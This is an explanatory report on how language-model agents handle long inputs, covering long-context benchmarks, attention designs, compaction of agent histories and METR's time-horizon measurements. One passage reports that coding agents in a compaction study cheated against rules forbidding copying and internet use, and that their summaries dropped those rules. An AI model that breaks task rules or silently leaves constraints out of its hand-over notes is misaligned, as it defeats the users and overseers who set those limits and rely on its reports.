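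Early models were sensitive to where information appeared in their input. For *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last and worse when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5 could do worse than with none.

In 2025, a report by Hong and colleagues drew attention to *context rot*, the decline in a model's performance as its input gets longer. Li and colleagues also use the term for the harm a model's abandoned attempts can do if they stay in the window. This second effect is close to what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, and it can occur well before the window is full.

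Models have become much better at finding facts. At 128,000 tokens, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B got 37.8% on Yen and colleagues' retrieval tests. Google's Gemma 4, a 2026 model with less than half as many weights, got 99.1%. The best commercial models were nearly perfect even at 512,000 tokens.

Models can accept long inputs and still answer unreliably. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them were less accurate with the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Meta had advertised a 10-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, but when asked about things the documents never mention, the model made up answers 44% of the time at the shorter length and 52% at the longer one.

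### Combining scattered facts

A model can pass a needle test while ignoring almost the entire input. Other tests require it to bring together facts from many places. Huang and colleagues used three of these as basic tests:

- **MRCR** hides eight related items in a long text, and the model has to work out which one the question refers to.
- **OOLong** has the model collect facts from distant parts of the input and combine them, for example into a count.
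- **GraphWalks** gives the model a long list of one-way links between points and asks it to follow them.

If the links in GraphWalks include A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, the points two steps from A are D and E. The model has to find the links from A before it can tell which others matter. The links it needs may be far apart in a list of thousands.

Huang and colleagues combined these with tests on more practical work, such as understanding code, and ran 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The table gives average scores over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and over the full range, for three of the best models:

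| Model | All tests, up to 128,000 | All tests, up to 1 million | Basic tests, up to 128,000 | Basic tests, up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 78.6 |

The overall scores understate the decline, because a third of each score comes from tests that stay the same length. Across all 26 models, the average loss was 24.3%. Some of the biggest losses reflect missing information rather than poor use of a long window, because the test program cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's window.

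The decline also depended on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on MRCR dropped from 85.0 to 49.7 when the average covered the full range. But it scored 98.3 on a test where the model has to label a new example after seeing a window full of labelled ones.

Models also did worse with longer inputs on other tests. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests whether models can analyse whole collections of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from the window and apply it. Most models solved 25% to 35% of the tasks with less than 4,000 tokens of material, but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. Longer material may also be harder to learn, so length alone may not explain this decline.

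Difficulty matters even when the length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did well on its easier tasks at about 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. The length of text a model can use therefore depends on the task. For example, a model may find a name anywhere in a million tokens but fail to combine twenty facts from 100,000 tokens.

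### Keeping track and learning from experience

Yen and colleagues looked at two abilities that matter more for long work than finding facts. *State tracking* is working out how things stand after a long series of changes, and *pattern learning* is predicting something new from many earlier observations.

One state-tracking task has 100 tables, each with three balls hidden under five cups. The input lists swaps of cups in order, and the model has to give the final positions of the balls on one table. A person with pen and paper could do this perfectly, given enough time. If each swap takes about 12 tokens, an input of 512,000 tokens contains over 40,000 swaps, but only about 400 of them affect the table in question. The model could pick these out and follow them one by one.

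At that length, even leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple guessing strategies on this task and two similar ones. Yen and colleagues had told the models not to rely on code. A short program can track cups without error, so an agent that can run programs would avoid this failure. It would still face the problem when changes are hard to put into a program, as in a negotiation where several people keep revising what they want.

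Pattern learning is closer to learning on the job. In one task, the model reads a long record of a strong chess player's games and must predict the player's next move in a position the player has never faced. In another, it must use a conference organiser's earlier rankings to infer what she values in research papers. More examples should help a learner that can use them. Some models did improve with moderately longer inputs, but most then got worse.

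Yen and colleagues put the results of different tasks on a common scale, where 0 is the average over all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 | Pattern learning, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
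| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Simple guessing | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The leading models remained well above chance in pattern learning, so they learned something from the window, but they did slightly worse with sixteen times as much text. This is a problem for the idea that a long enough window can replace months of experience, because a person who has watched a thousand of a player's games should predict her moves better than a person who has watched fifty.

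A model can make poor use of its examples. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to predict the next movement from a long list of market data. In two examples the answer matched the last number in the data, so the model treated this as the rule and ignored the rest of the input.

It isn't clear whether reasoning at length helps models use long inputs. Yen and colleagues found that several open-weight models trained to reason did worse than the base models they came from, often because they used up their allowance of 16,000 extra tokens before answering. Raising the allowance to 32,000 helped little. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, the performance of reasoning models generally fell less as inputs grew longer. Huang and colleagues ran each model with its developer's recommended settings, which may have given the models more room to reason. They also caution that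 the difference could come from other aspects of training.

These tests all predate the models of November 2026. According to NDTV Profit, Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. If independent tests confirm this, following links through a very long text may soon be about as reliable as finding a single fact in it. The result would be weaker evidence about pattern learning, because the GraphWalks input states every link.

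### Sparse attention

Developers can reduce the computation that long inputs require by having the network compare fewer pairs of tokens. In Zaheer and colleagues' design, each token attends to its neighbours, to a few tokens chosen at random, and to a few *global* tokens that are connected to all the others. If each token attends to 1,000 others, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the input's length, and a million tokens require about a billion comparisons instead of 500 billion.

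In exchange, the model loses direct access to most of the text. Information from a distant token may have to pass through several others, and each step takes another layer. Zaheer and colleagues prove that for at least one natural task, any sufficiently sparse design needs far more layers than full attention. The global tokens also mattered in practice. Without them, the network scored 85.1 on a question-answering test, compared with 88.5 for full attention.

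Newer designs choose which earlier tokens to look up based on the tokens' content. DeepSeek's V3.2 works this way, whereas its predecessor V3.1 uses full attention. In Huang and colleagues' tests up to 128,000 tokens, V3.2 without reasoning scored 51.7 on the basic tests, slightly above V3.1's 50.3, but 37.5 on the more practical ones, below V3.1's 41.5. The two models also differ in their training, so this is weak evidence about the design. Choosing tokens saves computation, but the cache still has to hold every token the model might look up later.

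### Recurrent designs

A *recurrent* layer saves memory as well. It keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates as it reads, instead of storing keys and values for every token. For example, a state of 32 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, at 2 bytes each, takes up about 1 megabyte however long the text is. One of Llama 3.1's attention layers would need about 4,100 megabytes for a million tokens.

The drawback is that the layer has to compress the text before the model has seen what it will need. If the state has lost a detail that a later question asks about, the layer can't go back to the text to find it. Cui and colleagues' proof about summaries applies here too, since no memory of fixed size is enough to determine whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. Many developers therefore combine recurrent layers with some attention layers. If three quarters of the layers in a model like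 Llama 3.1 were recurrent, its cache for a million tokens would shrink from 328 to about 82 gigabytes.

Kimi Linear is a combined design of this kind. In Yen and colleagues' tests, its chat version scored 98.4% on finding facts at 128,000 tokens, and it did better on MRCR than any other open-weight model they tested. So the combination can preserve precise recall. But Kimi Linear was barely better than guessing at state tracking at 128,000 tokens, even though one might expect a recurrent state to be good at keeping track of changes.

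Yen and colleagues also gave models a simulated market's orders in reverse. This should be much harder for a system that updates a running record, but Kimi Linear did about equally well both ways, so it apparently wasn't using its state to follow the market step by step. Huang and colleagues found that Kimi Linear scored lowest of 26 models on long, realistic tasks such as analysing several documents together. It is much smaller than most of the others, however, so its design may not be the cause.

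### The supply of memory chips

One forum contributor doubts that windows will keep growing as they have since 2019, because memory chips are no longer improving exponentially. Amodei sees longer windows as an engineering problem.

The memory formula supports the contributor's view. For a given design, the cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a company with a fixed number of chips could serve only about one twenty-fourth as many people with 24-million-token windows as with one-million-token windows. Chips therefore limit the total text a company can hold for all its users at once, and a longer window for one user leaves less room for the others.

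But developers can reduce the memory per token. Llama 3.1 already makes 64 sets of comparisons share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts its cache to an eighth of the size. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the cache, with some loss of precision. Making three quarters of the layers recurrent would reduce it by a further factor of four. With both changes, a year of speech would need about 980 gigabytes, only three times as much as a million tokens need without them.

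A context window large enough to hold a year of work may be possible with existing chips, but serving one user with it would be expensive. It would also be of limited use to a model that learns less from a long record than from a short one. For now, developers have good reason to keep most of a long job's record outside the window and retrieve only what the next steps need.

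## Carrying work from one window to the next

A job too long for one context window can continue in another only if the agent passes on what it has learned. Turing's worker could stop after any step and leave himself a note, but he was following a finished method. Someone working on an unsolved problem also has to write down which ideas have failed and which are still open.

### Ten minutes per person

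Ought, a research organisation, tried this with programmers. In its relay experiments, team members took turns working on a puzzle for ten minutes each. Each player read what earlier players had left in a shared document, tried to get further, and wrote notes for the next player.

One puzzle suggested for the game starts from 41,063,625, which is 345³. Its digits can be rearranged to form two other cubes, 384³ and 405³. Players have to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes, including itself. The programmer who suggested it didn't expect to get far in ten minutes but thought he would probably solve it in five hours, or 30 turns.

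Much of this work is easy to hand over. Cubes that use the same digits become identical when their digits are sorted, so one player might suggest grouping cubes that way, and the next might write the program. Counting upwards, the program finds the fifth member of the right group at 8,384³. But the puzzle asks for exactly five, so the program still has to check the larger twelve-digit cubes for a sixth. If the player runs out of time before that check and writes "solved", the next one may submit an unchecked answer. With the note "five found, sixth not ruled out", the next player can finish in a minute.

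Players reported that every handover took extra time and effort. One compared it to returning to his own project after a break. Without good notes on what he had tried and what to do next, he had to work it out again. Players took haphazard notes at first but gradually developed a shorthand and shared strategies. Some spent their turns tidying the notes and setting out clear next steps. One reader of the results had the impression that some problems were too big for anyone to solve in ten-minute turns.

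These are impressions, so they are better evidence of why catching up takes time than of how much time it takes. The amount matters a lot, though. If catching up takes four of the ten minutes, five hours of work needs 50 turns instead of 30. If it takes all ten, adding players doesn't help. A language model reads much faster than a person, but its only information about the job is what is in its window and its files.

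### One compaction, step by step

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. It works like this:

1. After each of the model's turns, the scaffold compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. Most scaffolds set this at 90% to 95% of the window.
2. When the count reaches the threshold, the scaffold asks the model for a summary. The prompt asks what the model has done, what it is doing now, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for important technical decisions, the reasons for them, and any requests or constraints from the user that should persist.
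3. The scaffold opens a fresh window containing its standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
4. The model resumes work, often by rereading files it had open before.

Suppose a scaffold triggers compaction at 380,000 tokens and the model writes a 4,000-token summary. The window then holds about 1% as much text, but the agent may have lost much less than 99% of the information it needs. If it was writing a program, the code is still on disk. But its reason for rejecting a simpler design, or a request the user made along the way, may have been only in the old window.

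### Other ways to free the window

A scaffold can put off compaction by clearing old tool output. An agent that loses a 30,000-token test log from two hours ago can usually run the test again. The version that Salle and colleagues tested keeps the most recent outputs, up to 40,000 tokens, and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The window still shows which tools the model used and with what inputs. Clearing takes little compute and can't introduce a false statement, because the model doesn't write anything. Anthropic reports that clearing improved results on an internal search test by 29%. But the model's own text keeps accumulating, so a long enough job still needs compaction.

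Files are another option. Agents that write code already keep much of their progress in files, and a scaffold can also save the entire conversation to disk before each compaction, so nothing is lost for good. But the model has to detect that something is missing from the summary before it will look for it.

An agent can also hand part of the job to a *subagent*, another run of a model with its own empty window. The subagent might read 200,000 tokens of documentation and return a 500-token answer, so the main agent's window grows by only 500. This is close to Christiano's scheme, in which Hugh sends questions to copies of himself. It has the same difficulty, because the main agent's request must include everything the subagent needs, and the subagent must judge which findings matter to a job it sees only part of.

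A *recursive language model* keeps a long input outside the context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the input or split it into pieces, and can call itself on each piece. To count how many letters in a ten-million-token archive mention a flood, it could split the archive into 1,000 pieces, call itself to count the matching letters in each, and add up the results. Because the original text stays available, the constant-memory limit on systems that only summarise does not apply.

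In earlier results that Salle and colleagues cite, a GPT-5 agent that relied on compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding information in a large collection of documents. It scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. A short summary can keep the few facts that a search turned up, but not a detail from every line.

### Compaction on long tasks

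Salle and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper without seeing its authors' code. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model. The researchers varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The two OpenAI models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, while no model averaged more than two at the highest.

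The threshold made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed about the same. The PostTrainBench scores were too noisy to support a conclusion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted so rarely that little can be learned from its results.

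They also compared five strategies at the lowest threshold: ordinary self-summaries, clearing tool output as well, saving the full history as well, removing the model's earlier reasoning before the summary, and having a smaller model write the summary. None was clearly better than ordinary self-summaries. On PaperBench, some were worse for some models:

| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
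|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Old tool output cleared | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Full history saved to disk | Similar | Similar | 0.24 |
| Earlier reasoning removed | Similar | 0.43 | Similar |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The PaperBench figures for each combination of model and setting come from about six runs, two on each of three papers. With so few runs, a loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed, and some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The experiment also mostly compared frequent compaction with infrequent compaction rather than with no compaction.

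It is still fairly good evidence that a strong model can go through many compactions on this kind of work. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse in runs with about eight or more, though this is harder to interpret because runs that are going badly also tend to be long. In its longest runs, it mostly repeated the same tests and reread the same files. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or may have had more training in continuing from them.

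### Rules that drop out of the summary

An agent can lose track of the rules it was given without its score changing. ProgramBench's task prompt has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, even though the summary prompt had an explicit instruction to include constraints. By the tenth summary, the average was 1.93, and by the thirtieth it was 2.65.

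Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns. If every compaction dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first, about 2.9 would be gone by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, partly because the models differ. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The OpenAI models also compact more often, so they probably account for most of the late summaries and part of the increase in missing rules.

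The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated in this experiment, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat that rule in a summary.

They also looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from half-finished code what it is building, but not that it was supposed to ask before changing the database.

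Salle and colleagues think that models write down what they need to continue the task, and that a prohibition is needed only to continue it correctly. A simple precaution is to copy the original instructions into every new window word for word. This wouldn't cover instructions the user adds later, unless the scaffold keeps those messages too.

### A harsher test

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, found much larger losses. They used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three screening runs: 79 web searches, 96 software bugs and 25 office-type tasks from an internal test. They took one successful run of each task and cut it off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model then had to compress the history up to that point to 10% of its length. The original agent continued from the summary, with the task prompt kept word for word and any files as they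 were at the cut.

The agent went on to finish 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models that wrote summaries. It finished 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best summariser, and 46.0% with those from the worst. As the cut moved from a quarter to three quarters of the way through, the success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6% on searches but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% on coding.

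Later cuts gave the summariser more history to compress in both cases, so the amount of history can't explain the difference. A coding agent's progress accumulates in the files. When the agent had already edited a file before the cut, it succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% when it hadn't. In a search, the agent's only progress is what it has read and concluded, and all of this has to be carried over in the summary.

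The summaries also changed how certain the agent's findings seemed. One question was about a school with a Latin name that had formed in the 1990s when a girls' school and a boys' school merged. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which had formed through such a merger, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. In the original run, it kept looking and eventually found Veritas College in South Africa. One summary presented Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted that wrong answer two actions later. Other summaries mentioned the doubt about the name, but most runs that continued from them settled on another school that didn't fit either.

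Every one of these summaries also treated the town as a gold-rush town, though the question didn't mention a gold rush. The agent had added the phrase to its own searches, and the summaries wrongly included it as part of the task. A fresh window can free an agent from a long record of its mistakes, but the summary carried into it can present a guess as fact.

Summarising can also help. In another search, the agent had spent 145 rounds on dozens of literary critics without choosing one. When GPT-5.6 Sol reread the record to summarise it, it identified two relevant search results that the agent had never opened. The agent then confirmed the answer in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

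### The missing comparison

CompAct-Bench makes compaction look more damaging than it probably is, because it also limited the agent to the number of actions the successful run had left at the cut. If that run took 20 actions and the cut came after 15, the agent had five. If it used two to reopen files, it had three left for the rest of the work. On each type of task, more than 90% of the failures came from running out of actions.

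The screening runs can't have been subject to this limit, since its value comes from the length of one of them. Solving a task three times out of three shows that the agent reliably finishes it, but the agent may still take longer on some runs than on others. Isolating the effect of compaction would require running the agent with its full history under the same limit. The main results don't include this comparison, so the 56.7% doesn't show that compaction caused the agent to fail 43.3% of the tasks.

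Chen and colleagues did run the agent without any history, under the same limit. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search: summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding: original files, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding: edited files, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
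| Coding: edited files and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

The third row shows how much the limit matters. With the early cut, the agent in this condition started the task from scratch, with about three quarters as many actions available as the successful run had used. It failed more than half the time on tasks it had previously solved in every run, even though it had no summary that could mislead it.

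In search, the summary raised the success rate by 26 to 27 percentage points wherever the cut came, so later summaries were no less useful by this measure. Success still fell as the cut came later, by about as much with a summary as without one. With a perfect handover it shouldn't have fallen at all, because the remaining work shrinks along with the limit on remaining actions. Chen and colleagues argue that this limit can't be the whole explanation, since searches with more actions left did not succeed significantly more often than others cut at the same stage.

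Salle and colleagues gave their agents hours to work, so an agent that had forgotten something could usually look it up again. Nearly all progress on their tasks also stayed on disk. Their scoring gave partial credit, whereas CompAct-Bench counts a task as solved or failed.

The two studies also differ in how severe the compression was, but the 10% figure can be misleading because the coding histories in CompAct-Bench were short. At the early cut they averaged 2,300 tokens, which left about 230 for the summary, and no real scaffold would compact so early. One tenth of a 160,000-token history would be 16,000 tokens, enough for a long report. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, the models also chose the length of their summaries.

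The studies suggest that compaction does little harm when most of the work is in files and the agent has time to recover the rest, but more harm when the agent's progress consists of what it has come to believe. Much research progress is of this second kind. A scientist's half-finished project includes her data, which she can store, but also her sense of which explanations are still plausible and how far she trusts each result.

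### Training models to summarise

Developers can train models to write better summaries. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, began by measuring how much the summaries matter. They had GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, try to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and changed only which model summarised its work. It solved 50.5% with its own summaries, 55.5% with Qwen3.5-27B's and 49.0% with a third model's.

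Their training method makes compaction part of reinforcement learning. The model works on a task until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its window remain, writes a summary, and continues with the summary and its last two turns. It can do this up to three times. A program then checks whether the task is solved, and the result becomes the reward for everything the model wrote along the way, including the summaries, which are not graded separately.

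The final reward may come long after an early summary, so the training program has to decide how much credit the summary deserves. A second network, called a critic, predicts how well the task will go, and each token gets an advantage that depends on whether things turned out better or worse than predicted. The program then reduces this advantage for earlier stretches of work:

adjusted advantage = (γλ)ᴺ × advantage within the stretch

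Here γλ is a number slightly below 1, and N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later stretches. If γλ is 0.9999 and 20,000 tokens follow, the advantage shrinks to about 14% of its value. Without this adjustment, the program would treat the end of every stretch as the end of the task. Li and colleagues found that leaving out the adjustment lowered the score of a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 66.4% to 63.0%.

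They trained GLM-4.5-Air in several ways and tested every version with compaction, on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents working at a command line:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| By reward, without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries not trained | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction, summaries trained | 66.4% | 26.2% |

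On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain came from the reward training in general and from practice at continuing after a compaction, rather than from training the summaries themselves. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the gain depended on training the summaries. The summaries became longer and more detailed with that training and shorter without it.

The study also tests the model without compaction, a comparison missing from CompAct-Bench's main results. Before this training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8% of the SWE-bench tasks with an 80,000-token window and compaction, and 59.5% with a single 160,000-token window. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 21.3% and 20.6%. These differences are well within the noise, so compaction seems to barely reduce performance on coding tasks of this length, even for a fairly small model. Li and colleagues say developers have since used their method in training the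 much larger GLM-5.2.

This training matters to the wider question about imitation because it needs no human examples. People rarely write notes for a reader who has their abilities but none of their memories, so human text is a poor source of such notes. Reward can teach a model to write them anyway, but it favours only what helps the final score. If the test doesn't check whether the agent followed a rule, the training doesn't reward the model for keeping that rule in its summaries.

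### One model, two harnesses

Suppose a researcher tests a model on small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. The model solves 60% of the games with a standard harness used for every developer's models, and nearly all of them with a harness that uses the model developer's own context management.

The model is the same, so its weights can't explain the gap. With the standard harness, it falls short on games it can solve under other conditions. A gap like this would make sense for games with unknown rules, because what the player has learned about them exists only in the history of play. In this respect, such games are more like CompAct-Bench's searches than its coding tasks.

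The two scores wouldn't be enough to tell which part of the context management made the difference. It might preserve more of the model's reasoning, produce better summaries, or match the conditions the model was trained under. Li and colleagues' results show that such a match can matter. Ordinary reward training raised GLM-4.7-Flash to 52.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but turning on compaction during testing lowered its score to 48.2%. The version of GLM-4.5-Air trained with compaction scored 66.4% with it and 61.8% with a long window and no compaction.

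So a low score with one harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A high score is better evidence that the model has the ability, but only when using that harness. Managing a game's history well enough to learn its rules also doesn't show that the system could retain what it learns over weeks in a job.

### Skills that are hard to write down

In a June 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Dwarkesh Patel argues that text summaries will be a brittle way to pass on what a worker learns from experience, except in software engineering, where so much is already text. He compares this to teaching someone the saxophone through a long written summary of what earlier students had learned, because the new student would still have to learn to play, however good the notes were.

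He also says that when he and Claude Code worked out a software improvement that took some effort to find, the agent would often undo it after a compaction because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

Better notes can fix this second problem. OpenCode already prompts the model to record technical decisions and its reasons for them, and training like Li and colleagues' would reward a summary that stopped an agent from breaking its own work. Better notes wouldn't help the saxophone player, because she couldn't write her skill down even with unlimited space.

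Many skills lie between the two. In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that people are valuable because they don't need a separate training process for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

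A sentence such as "macrophages look slightly greyer here" would lose most of what the biologist knows. An agent could instead save 50 images with her verdicts and load them whenever it needed to judge a new one. This would preserve much more if the model could learn the distinction from the images, but models' mixed results at learning patterns from long inputs suggest that it often couldn't. Updating the weights would avoid having to reload everything into the context window.

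The compaction studies are little help in judging Patel's objection. They test whether an agent can finish a task after losing part of its history, and an agent could pass every one of these tests without getting better at a job through weeks of doing it.

Patel expects companies to announce some form of continual learning soon, but thinks reaching human level may take another five to ten years. One reader of his essay replied that learning within the context window might be enough if developers trained models in a wide enough range of situations. Such agents could learn an unfamiliar job as they worked, keeping notes in files. CompactionRL trains a small part of that ability on coding tasks where an agent can put most of what it needs to remember into words.

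## How systems perform on tasks of hours and days

To finish a long task, an agent needs accurate steps, relevant training, enough room in its context window and good notes. METR's time horizon measures their combined effect in human working time, so we can compare it with the days and months that people spend learning a job.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR mostly tests agents on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates when it has new results, describes the procedure:

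1. Skilled people attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR times them. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
3. Each agent attempts every task six times, within limits on tokens and time. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs that scored well by cheating.
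4. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rates and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks.

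METR doesn't count a job as a long task if it splits easily into independent pieces. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent has to carry information forward through such a task, so the time horizon is a reasonable test of the context window and the notes that supplement it.

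METR's measure is a weaker test of learning, because the people it times are new to the task. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. The tests don't include anyone who has had six months in the job to get better at it.

The time horizon also differs from how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly.

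### From minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and it has since added newer models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
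| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures predate a March 2026 correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figures also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set and rose by more than half when the set changed.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 of 170 in the original set. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks so long that the agent fails about half of them. If an agent still succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks, its estimated horizon depends on how the success curve continues at longer task lengths, where there are hardly any data. The horizon would be 37 hours if the curve's slope, β, were 1, and 66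 hours if it were 0.6.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

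The week-long time horizon is less certain than the one-hour horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. If those estimates are wrong by a factor of two, the horizon could be too.

The new tasks also include some that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on those. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which people did better than the models. Both results matter for the argument from short steps, because long research depends on choosing what to do next, and that choice is similar to deciding what is worth testing or which argument is good.

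The time a task takes humans may be a misleading measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in that period was less impressive than it looked. The same reasoning can't explain the growth since then.

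### The gap between 50% and 80%

Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent's 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, the ratio was lower and fell further as models improved. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
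| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

A constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR's curve puts it at 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, the constant rate predicts a failure rate of 6% rather than 20%. For tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the constant rate underestimates success instead. It predicts 10% success at 16 hours, while a curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons gives 33%.

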